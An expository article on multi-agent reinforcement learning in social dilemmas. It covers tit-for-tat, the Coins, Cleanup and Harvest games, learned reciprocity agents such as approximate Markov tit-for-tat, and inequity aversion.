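# Reciprocity and Inequity Aversion in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

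## Social dilemmas that unfold over time and the agents that play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their interests often partly conflict. Everyone who lives on a river benefits when it is clean, but each person does even better by leaving the cleaning to others, and if everyone does this, the river stays dirty. Economists and psychologists call such situations social dilemmas. Programs that learn to maximise their own rewards handle them badly, and since about 2017 researchers have tried to fix this with ideas from the study of human cooperation. One is reciprocity, which means treating a co-player (any other agent in the same game) well or badly according to how it has behaved. Another is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that designers build into an agent's objective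 as a penalty. Both ideas are older than the learning agents, and most of the early work on them used games much simpler than the river example.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

The simplest of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation devised around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. These are the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), with the player's own payoff first:

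| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. Defection is therefore the better choice whatever the co-player does, but if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since it averages only 2.5 each.

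Repetition can give selfish players a reason to cooperate, but only if they do not know when the game will end. In a match of known length, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the end is unknown, defecting now can reduce later rewards. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and that the co-player cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. Steady cooperation earns $3/(1-\delta)$ in expectation. Steady defection earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, an expected total of $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is worse than steady cooperation when $\delta$ exceeds one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, an expected total of $5/(1-\delta^2)$, which is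 worse than steady cooperation when $\delta$ exceeds two thirds. A purely selfish player facing this co-player should therefore cooperate when $\delta$ is above two thirds. Axelrod described this condition as a large enough shadow of the future.

The copying strategy is tit-for-tat, which became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) sets out the rules. In the first tournament, fourteen invited programs each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of themselves and a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each in a match, and two that always defected would score 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average score of 504. It also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs and for which Axelrod published the first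 set of results and hid the length of the matches.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is never the first to defect (*nice*), answers a defection at once (*provocable*), resumes cooperating as soon as the co-player does (*forgiving*), and follows a pattern that the co-player can recognise and adapt to (*clear*). It also never outscores the co-player in a single match, unlike extortionate strategies, which make cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

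Tit-for-tat did well among other cooperative programs that rarely made mistakes, but it did less well when conditions changed. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and replayed them as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five and then a final among the group winners, over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests and another nice program won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%, so the results supported niceness much more strongly than tit-for-tat in particular. A decade later, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate relative that can break out of cycles of retaliation won 31%. When the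 researchers flipped one move in a hundred at random, tit-for-tat fell behind that relative, which came tenth. In a field of 272 strategies, many of them produced by machine training, no program from the 1980s finished above sixteenth place.

Designers of learning agents still use the four properties as a specification, though some are hard to meet in that setting. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out that, to be clear, an agent has to respond to its co-player's conduct within the same play of the game. Otherwise the co-player cannot learn the effects of its conduct.

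### What a reinforcement learning agent learns

Tit-for-tat is a rule written by a person, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to learn its own. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy*, here usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less, with a reward $t$ steps away weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

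Many agents learn through a *Q-function*, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the agent corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent just received plus its highest estimate for any action in $s'$, minus its previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this error the agent adds to its previous estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one in case its estimates are wrong.

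An *intrinsic reward* is a reward the designer adds to the game's own, such as a penalty for having more than the other agents. *Self-play* means training an agent against copies of itself, which is how many of the strongest chess and Go programs were trained.

An *independent learner* maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the co-player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating yields an average reward of $3p$ and defecting yields $5p+(1-p)$, which is higher by $1+p$. This difference is positive for every $p$ and largest when the co-player always cooperates. Each agent therefore learns to defect whatever the other does, and its updates contain no term for how its own defection changes what the other learns.

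Repeating the game does not by itself lead these agents to cooperate. A policy needs some record of past play to reciprocate, and Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, observe that an agent acting only on what it currently observes has none. Adding memory makes reciprocity possible but not necessarily likely. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that even in the simplest repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a memory of one round, learning can settle on mutual defection more readily than on cooperation. This is why self-play does poorly here, even though it works very well in games with a winner and a loser.

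### From single moves to policies

Nobody overfishes a lake by pressing a button marked "defect". Overfishing is a long run of ordinary acts, each harmless in some circumstances, and it takes some skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built this into a definition. They start from a Markov game, in which the players move through a series of states and each new state depends on the last one and on everybody's actions. To the game they add two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. Let two players draw policies from these sets and play the game out. The long-run payoffs fill in a two-by-two table like the one above: $R$ to each of two cooperators, $P$ to each of two defectors, $T$ to a defector who meets a cooperator and $S$ to that cooperator. The game is a *sequential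 social dilemma* if there are states from which these payoffs satisfy

- $R > P$, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- $R > S$, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- $2R > T + S$, so that it also beats taking turns at exploitation;
- and either $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The definition applies to a game together with a way of sorting policies into cooperative and defecting sets, and the sorting takes judgement. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so Leibo and colleagues measured a behaviour and set thresholds on it. Policies that fall between the thresholds can belong to neither set.

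In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent for a while, and firing gives no direct reward, so the rate of firing served as the measure of defection. After 40 million training steps, independent learners fired often where apples were scarce and much less where they were plentiful. Such learners thus usually end in mutual defection, though a rich enough environment can prevent it. Agents that discounted the future less defected more readily, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters get a larger reward if both are close by when one of them catches the prey. Both games yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas with similar payoff tables, yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival and hunting together are both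 hard to learn, and larger networks were better at both, but a payoff table doesn't show whether defecting or cooperating is the harder behavior to learn.

For more than two players the table becomes unwieldy, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. For one player in a group of $N$, the diagram plots two curves against $\ell$, the number of other players who cooperate: the player's average payoff if it cooperates, $C(\ell)$, and its average payoff if it defects, $D(\ell)$. In a dilemma, a player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, $C(N-1) > D(0)$, and better than when it cooperates alone, $C(N-1) > C(0)$. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, when many do,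 or both. In the first case, players have a reason to defect out of fear of being the only cooperator. In the second, the motive is greed, because a lone defector among cooperators does better than they do. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs has both motives, since $D(0)=1 > C(0)=0$ and $D(1)=5 > C(1)=3$.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Three small grid-world games recur in nearly all of this research.

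**Coins**, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, is the closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players move about a grid where coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. The version of Eccles and colleagues uses a five-by-five grid and episodes of 500 steps. A player earns a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking one's own coin therefore adds 1 to the *collective return*, the total of all agents' returns, and taking the other's coin subtracts 1. With one coin of each colour, and an equal chance of reaching a coin first when both players want it, two players who keep to their own colour get 1 each. If both go for every coin, they get 0 each on average. If only one does, that player gets 1.5 on average and the other gets −0.5. These payoffs rank in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs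 of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

**Cleanup** is a public goods problem, in which someone has to give up reward to provide a benefit that everyone shares. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents earn +1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, but waste building up in a river elsewhere on the map slows their growth, and above a certain level of waste no apples grow at all. Every episode begins above that level. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for doing so and are away from the apples while they work. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if no one cleans, everyone earns zero.

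In **Harvest**, apples again give a reward of +1, but cooperating means leaving some unpicked. The probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A spot with three or more apples nearby refills in about 20 steps on average, and a spot with only one nearby takes about 200. A patch that the agents have picked clean stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Discounting makes the dilemma worse, because at $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of an apple now.

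In both Cleanup and Harvest, Hughes and colleagues also gave every agent a *fining beam*. A hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and a miss takes nothing. No agent receives these points, so each hit lowers the collective return by 51. The user loses reward immediately, but the whole group benefits if the target then behaves better, so a selfish agent would rather leave punishment to others.

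The motives for defecting differ between Cleanup and Harvest. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast reimplementations, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew Schelling diagrams by mixing agents trained on the group's total reward (cooperators) with agents trained on their own (defectors). In their version of Cleanup, the motive was greed. Apples grew only if there were at least three cooperators, but once enough agents were cleaning, an agent got more reward by stopping. In Harvest, the motive was fear. On the open map, a single defector hurt everyone badly by taking the last apple in patch after patch. The curves could shift if the cooperators and defectors were produced in other ways.

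Independent learners do about as badly as the theory suggests. In Harvest, Eccles and colleagues found that selfish agents did well early in training, then worse as they got better at picking apples. By the end of training, the average apple was picked a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas picking at a steady rate would have put the average at the halfway mark. In *SocialJax*, selfish agents had mean returns of 39 in Coins, 67 in open Harvest and zero in Cleanup, while agents trained on a common reward reached 164, 420 and 970.

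Rewarding every agent for the group's total, instead of relying on reciprocity, can reduce that total. An agent that receives the group's reward whatever it does has trouble learning which of its actions helped, and it may learn to contribute little. In Cleanup, Guo and colleagues got their best return, 1,780, from agents that valued a co-player's reward half as much as their own. Eccles and colleagues add that selfish newcomers can exploit agents trained on a common reward, and that outside the laboratory one agent often cannot see what another is earning. Hughes and colleagues object more fundamentally that using a shared objective assumes the altruism whose emergence they set out to explain.

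These games remain hard for newer and far more capable systems. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) put eight large language models into versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Each model played in teams of five copies, which learned by keeping notes from one trial to the next, with no further training. In the Cleanup variant, nearly every model's teams left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents as the trials went on. In the Harvest variant, every team ate the last apple before the trial was over. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest, but from the third trial on, almost all of its agents had concluded in their notes that restraint mostly benefited their rivals. Small differences in ranking mean little with three sampled set-ups per model, but the drift was nearly always away from cooperation, as one would expect from a Schelling diagram.

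### Conduct and outcomes

Reciprocity and inequity aversion can both counter this drift, and in a short game they can look alike. A reciprocating agent responds to what its co-player did and whether that kind of act helps or harms, while an inequity-averse agent responds to outcomes. In the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, an inequity-averse agent loses utility whenever it is behind or ahead of the others, however the gap arose.

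Reciprocity and inequity aversion respond differently to luck. Suppose that one agent in Harvest happens to start beside the densest patch and picks it carefully, always leaving enough apples for the patch to regrow. It soon has more apples than anyone else. A reciprocator has no reason to retaliate, since the lucky agent has done no harm, but an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine it. Hughes and colleagues list this reliance on outcomes among the limits of their inequity-averse agents, and expect it to cause trouble where chance plays a large part. The distinction between judging conduct and judging outcomes is less clear in practice, because a program needs some measure of conduct, usually the effect that an action can be expected to have on an agent's return. Still, an agent that judges by expected rather than realised effects can excuse bad luck.

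In the opposite case, every agent behaves equally badly. If all five agents in Cleanup stand in the field and wait, the river stays polluted and every return is zero. An inequity-averse agent would have no inequality to react to. A reciprocator would have no reason to start cleaning, because none of its four co-players are doing so.

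## Tit-for-tat built from two learned policies

Tit-for-tat copies its co-player's last move, but in a game such as Coins no single move counts as cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017, revised 2018) replaced the two moves with two learned policies, one cooperative and one selfish, and replaced the copying with a rule for switching between them. They called the result approximate Markov tit-for-tat because neural networks only approximate the policies and values that the theory requires.

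### Debit, threshold and punishment

Both policies are trained through self-play, but with different rewards. For the selfish policy, $\pi^D$, each agent receives only its own reward. For the cooperative policy, $\pi^C$, each receives the sum of both players' rewards, so the two learn as if a single program controlled them. In Coins, the selfish pairs learned to grab every coin, and the cooperative pairs learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

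After training, the agent meets an unknown co-player and plays one game with it. The agent has policies for both seats, so at each step it can compare the action that the co-player took, $a_t$, with the one that the cooperative policy would have taken in the same state, $\pi^C_2(s_t)$. The difference in value to the co-player is the *debit*:

$$D_t = Q^{2}_{CC}(s_t, a_t) - Q^{2}_{CC}(s_t, \pi^C_2(s_t))$$

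Here $Q^{2}_{CC}$ is the co-player's expected return if both players follow the cooperative policies from the next step on. The debit is therefore what the co-player would gain from this one action if both players cooperated afterwards.

The agent adds the debits to a running total $W$ and follows $\pi^C$ as long as $W$ stays below a threshold $T$. When $W$ passes $T$, the agent follows $\pi^D$ for $k$ steps, then resets $W$ to zero and cooperates again. It chooses $k$ so that the punishment reduces the co-player's return by more than $\alpha W$, where $\alpha$ is a constant greater than 1. Raising $T$ makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its estimates but lets a co-player defect more before the agent punishes it. Raising $\alpha$ increases the penalty for defection but also makes false alarms more harmful.

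In an example with Axelrod's payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9, $T=1$ and $\alpha=1.5$, small estimation errors have already brought $W$ to 0.3, which is below the threshold for punishment. The co-player then defects and gets 5 instead of 3, a debit of 2. This raises $W$ to 2.3 and triggers a punishment, which has to reduce the co-player's payoff by more than $1.5 \times 2.3 = 3.45$. Mutual defection gives the co-player 1 instead of 3, so one round reduces its payoff by 2 and two rounds reduce it by $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$. The agent therefore defects for two rounds. Over the three rounds, the co-player gets 5, 1 and 1, a discounted total of 6.71, compared with 8.13 if it had cooperated.

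One round of punishment would not have been enough at any discount factor, because the co-player would gain 2 by defecting and lose only 2 in the next round. One round is enough for ordinary tit-for-tat because the offender has to cooperate and earn 0 before tit-for-tat cooperates again. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent goes back to cooperating after $k$ steps whatever the co-player does in the meantime, but choosing $k$ lets it deter less patient co-players. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a co-player with a discount factor of 0.6 earns 7.81 against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 7.5 by always cooperating. Three rounds of mutual defection after each offence would make cooperation the better choice for that co-player.

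Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a long enough punishment exists if, from every state, permanent mutual defection would cause the co-player a large enough loss. This loss must exceed the largest debit that any single action can produce in any state, divided by the discount factor because punishment starts one step after the offence. With such a punishment, a co-player that knows exactly how the agent works does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the condition is $2/(1-\delta) > 2/\delta$, which holds when $\delta$ is above one half. The proof assumes exact values, no noise, and that the co-player can do no better during a punishment than to follow the selfish policy.

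In a real game, the agent has to estimate the debit, which it does by simulating two batches of copies of the current game. In one batch, the co-player starts with the action it took, and in the other with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. Both players then follow the cooperative policies, and the estimate is the difference between the co-player's average rewards in the two batches. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a network to output the values directly, which avoids the simulation but is hard to get right. Small biases add up over many steps, and the network has to be accurate about actions that cooperative players never choose, such as taking the other player's coin. The network maintained cooperation in Coins only after extra training on games that included selfish and random moves, and it still worked less well than simulation.

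### The tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. Two cooperative Pong players simply hit the ball back and forth. The tournament had 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. Write $S_1(X,Y)$ for the average reward of a player with strategy $X$ against one with strategy $Y$, and $S_2(X,Y)$ for the average reward of that co-player. With $C$ for always cooperating and $D$ for always defecting, the three measures are:

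- *self-match*, $S_1(X,X)$, which is what the strategy earns against itself;
- *safety*, $S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D)$, which is what it earns against a defector minus what a defector would have earned in its place;
- *incentive to cooperate*, $S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D)$, which is how much better a co-player does by always cooperating with it than by always defecting.

The results in Coins were as follows.

| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
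|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim Trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The tit-for-tat agent was the only one against which a co-player earned more by cooperating than by grabbing every coin. Cooperating earned the co-player 65 and grabbing every coin earned it 32, whereas the same two policies earned 68 and 109 against a pure cooperator. Two tit-for-tat agents playing together earned nearly as much as two pure cooperators.

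The agent was only partly protected against defectors. A defector scored 32 points against it, compared with 2 against another defector. The agent offers to cooperate again after every punishment, so a player that never learns exploits each new offer. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising $\alpha$ with each punishment.

The Pong results are less clear. The published summary gives an incentive of 2.5 and a safety score of −1, but the full table of pairings implies about 0 and −4. The same researchers later ran a tournament with the same trained policies and got 2.6 and −5.2.

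Grim Trigger cooperates until the co-player's first defection and then defects for good. The version in the tournament treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection. Cooperative policies from separate training runs often take different routes to the same coin, so Grim Trigger began defecting almost at once, even against cooperators. It earned 109 against a pure cooperator, the same as a pure defector did, and 2 against itself. The debit avoids this problem because it measures an action's value to the co-player. If the co-player takes a different route but reaches its own coin just as soon, the debit is zero on average.

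Testing an agent against fixed opponents cannot show whether a learner would find a cleverer way to cheat it. To test this in Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich kept one player's policy fixed and trained a selfish learner against it from scratch. Learners trained against a pure cooperator learned to exploit it. Those trained against a pure defector also learned to take every coin, but more slowly, because a skilled defector leaves a beginner few coins to practise on. Learners trained against the tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. A designer who cares only about their own agent's reward would therefore have reason to prefer this agent to a selfish one. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same experiment in Pong, but the learning algorithm was too unstable when future rewards were weighted heavily enough for the punishment to matter.

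### What the agent needs to know

The agent needs to know the co-player's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate debits during play. It must also see the co-player's actions and have a simulator fast enough to run many copies of the game at every step.

It also needs a single co-player. In a group, switching to $\pi^D$ punishes everyone, and sometimes the player that ought to return a favour isn't the one that received it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies a four-player game in which each player could help the next one round a circle but not the one that had helped it. The group scored 0.058 points per step with tit-for-tat between pairs, and 0.653 with a version that tracked who was helping whom across the whole group. However, when the agents had to detect cooperation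 themselves instead of being given that information, a player scored more by defecting against them than by cooperating. The amount of training also grows exponentially with the number of players, because each agent needs a separate policy for every set of co-players it might help.

Finally, both players need the same idea of what cooperation is. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and that all such pairs divide the rewards in the same way. This is reasonable in Coins, where the players have symmetrical positions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple game where it fails. Two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and otherwise they get nothing. An agent trained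 to maximise the total reward chooses B, and one trained to maximise the smaller reward chooses S. When they meet, both get nothing, although each is cooperating by its own standard. Stastny and colleagues adapted the tit-for-tat agent to accept several standards of fairness, which significantly increased cooperation. Some failures remained, because the more arrangements an agent accepts, the more easily a co-player can insist on the one that benefits it most.

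### Judging by one's own rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, removed the need to see what the co-player does. Their new agent still has a cooperative and a selfish policy, trained as before, but it chooses between them by looking only at its own rewards. Let $\rho_{CC}$ be the agent's average reward per step when both players cooperate and $\rho_{CD}$ its average when it cooperates and the co-player defects. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above

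$$T = (1-\lambda)\,\rho_{CC} + \lambda\,\rho_{CD}$$

and defects while it is below, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is.

With Axelrod's payoffs and $\lambda = 0.05$, the threshold is 2.85. Suppose both players cooperate for ten rounds and the co-player then defects. The agent has earned 30 points in eleven rounds, an average of 2.73, so it switches to defection. If the co-player cooperates in the next round, the agent gets 5, its average rises to 2.92, and it resumes cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare this way of making amends to giving flowers as an apology. The agent also tolerates more defections after a longer run of cooperation. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the co-player could defect five times in a row without bringing the agent's average below 2.85.

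Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees about long-run average reward. If the co-player always cooperates, both players' averages approach those of mutual cooperation. If the co-player keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the co-player's own average can be no higher than under mutual defection. The second guarantee does not cover a co-player that exploits the agent slightly without pushing the agent's average below the threshold. Both guarantees require that the long-run average reward for a given pair of policies does not depend on where the game starts, so no mistake can have a permanent effect. Harvest breaks this condition because a stripped patch never grows back.

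Early in a game, an agent's average may be low just because of bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore replaced $\rho_{CC}$ with a threshold low enough that the average stayed above it in most simulated games between cooperators. They tested the agent in Fishery, where two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if a player leaves it alone, it swims across and matures, and the other player can catch it for 3 points. The agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

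In Pong the agent did slightly better than approximate Markov tit-for-tat, with much less computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the game so that a player who conceded a point usually lost nothing but one time in ten lost 20, which kept the expected loss at 2.

| Agent and game | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-reward agent, ordinary Pong | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
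| Tit-for-tat agent, ordinary Pong | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Own-reward agent, risky Pong | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Tit-for-tat agent, risky Pong | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, co-players did better by defecting against the agent that judged by its own rewards. Over 1,000 steps, the large losses were too rare to show reliably whether the co-player was trying to score. The tit-for-tat agent was almost unaffected because it calculates the expected effect of each action. When playing with its own kind, however, it lost more points than the simpler agent did. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent would need to use both kinds of evidence. They note that people use both, and often give outcomes more weight than would be optimal. In one experiment, a person chose between a die that usually split money equally and one that usually split it unequally. Others' responses depended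 heavily on how the die had landed, not just on which die the person had chosen.

### Retaliation without prior training

Both of these agents finish training before they meet a co-player. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, designed an algorithm that learns to cooperate and to retaliate while the game is going on. It plays the same symmetric game again and again, and learns separate Q-functions for cooperating, for retaliating against each player and for what each player could gain by defecting. After a defection, it retaliates for a number of games given by

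$$K = \left\lceil \frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r} \right\rceil$$

where the co-player gets $V^d$ in a game in which it defects, $V^c$ if it cooperates and $V^r$ if the others retaliate. The brackets mean rounding up. With Axelrod's payoffs $K$ is 1, which makes defection break even, since 5 followed by 1 is the same as 3 twice. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more round of retaliation made the algorithm significantly more robust.

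They prove that no player can do better in the long run by switching to another algorithm while the rest use this one. In their tests, selfish learners never scored higher against it than it scored against itself. The algorithm requires all the agents to see one another's actions and rewards, and to share the random seed that determines when they explore, so that they don't mistake exploration for defection. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) list these requirements as drawbacks in *Kant-Q*. Their own algorithm does not use separate values for each combination of actions or need the shared seed to converge, but it does not protect against defectors.

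### Swapping perspectives

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need to know the co-player's rewards. Their agent estimates how the co-player is doing by asking how it would do itself in the co-player's place. It has a Q-function $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$ for its own return, given its own action $a_i$ and the co-player's action $a_j$. It also learns a model that predicts $\hat a_j$, the co-player's response to $a_i$, from how the co-player has behaved so far. Swapping the two actions in the agent's own Q-function gives a rough value for the co-player. The agent then adds or subtracts it:

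$$Q^C_i(s,a_i,a_j) = Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \alpha^C\, Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

$$Q^D_i(s,a_i,a_j) = Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) - \alpha^D\, Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

The agent learns a cooperative policy from the first and a punishing policy from the second. The weights $\alpha^C$ and $\alpha^D$ set how much the co-player's estimated return counts. Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish policy, the punishing policy is trained to lower the co-player's return.

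In a single round of Morri and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With both weights set to 1, cooperating is worth $3+3=6$ and defecting $4+0=4$ if the model predicts that the co-player will cooperate. If it predicts defection, cooperating is worth $0+4=4$ and defecting $1+1=2$. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates either way, which leaves it open to exploitation. With the minus sign, which subtracts the co-player's reward, defecting is better either way.

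To decide which policy to use, the agent keeps a running total $G_t$ of how far the co-player has let it down:

$$G_t = \max\{0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t\}$$

$$\delta_t = \sum_{a} \pi^C_i(a \mid s)\, Q^C_i(s,a_i,a) - Q^C_i(s,a_i,a_j)$$

The sum in $\delta_t$ is the value the agent would expect if the co-player chose its action as the agent's own cooperative policy would. The last term is the value given the co-player's actual action. The term for the co-player's return is the same in both parts and cancels out, so $\delta_t$ measures the agent's own loss, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit measures the co-player's gain. Once $G_t$ passes a threshold, the agent follows the punishing policy for $K$ steps and resets $G_t$ to zero. Because $G_t$ cannot fall below zero, a co-player cannot save up credit for later defections, which it can do against the agent that conditions on its average reward.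 However, $K$ is fixed, so the punishment is not guaranteed to outweigh what the co-player gained.

Morri and colleagues paired the agent with one that learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Two PPO agents playing each other end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers also used the Stag Hunt, in which hunting together pays best but hunting alone pays worst, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players name numbers from 2 to 10 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. These are the combined rewards of both players at the end of training:

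| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO with pre-trained switching agent | PPO with switching agent that is still learning | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The threat of punishment was essential in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the agent used only its cooperative policy, it earned 0.7 and the PPO agent earned 3.7. When it switched between its two policies, the PPO agent learned to cooperate, even if the switching agent started untrained and learned alongside it. This result goes further than Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with a learner, in which the teacher had fixed policies and knew the learner's rewards.

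An agent can safely use its own rewards as a guide to another player's only if the two sets of rewards are alike. Morri and colleagues argue that the players need only the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes. They tested this by giving one player quite different payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma: 9 for exploiting, 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −4 for being exploited. Two of their agents still learned to cooperate. The method would have more difficulty with a co-player that wanted something else entirely, and so far it works only with two players.

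Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player miniature of Cleanup in which an agent can zap the other and disable it for five steps. Two PPO agents earned a combined 14, a PPO agent and a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent and one that always cooperated earned 18. The ranges across the five runs overlap, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent did get its co-player to clean more, 189 units of waste against 160 in the other two pairings. It also tried to zap about twice as often as the agent that always cooperated. A zapped agent can't clean, so the punisher loses apples too. Morri and colleagues think the main difficulty in this game is dividing up the work. Their switching rule can't distinguish a co-player that is taking advantage from one that has left the river because the other agent is already cleaning it.

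## Agents penalised for earning more or less than others

An inequity-averse agent only compares rewards, which is simpler than working out what a co-player is doing and why, as a switching agent must. Economists developed the idea of inequity aversion to explain how people behave in experiments with real money.

In one of these experiments, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (1999), most offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none were below 20%, and responders often rejected low ones. Other results seemed to contradict these. People accepted very unequal outcomes in competitive markets, and many free-rode on public goods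 unless others could pay to punish them. Fehr and Schmidt argued that they could explain all these results by assuming that some people are selfish and others dislike inequality enough to give up money to reduce it.

### The two weights

Suppose that $n$ players receive payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

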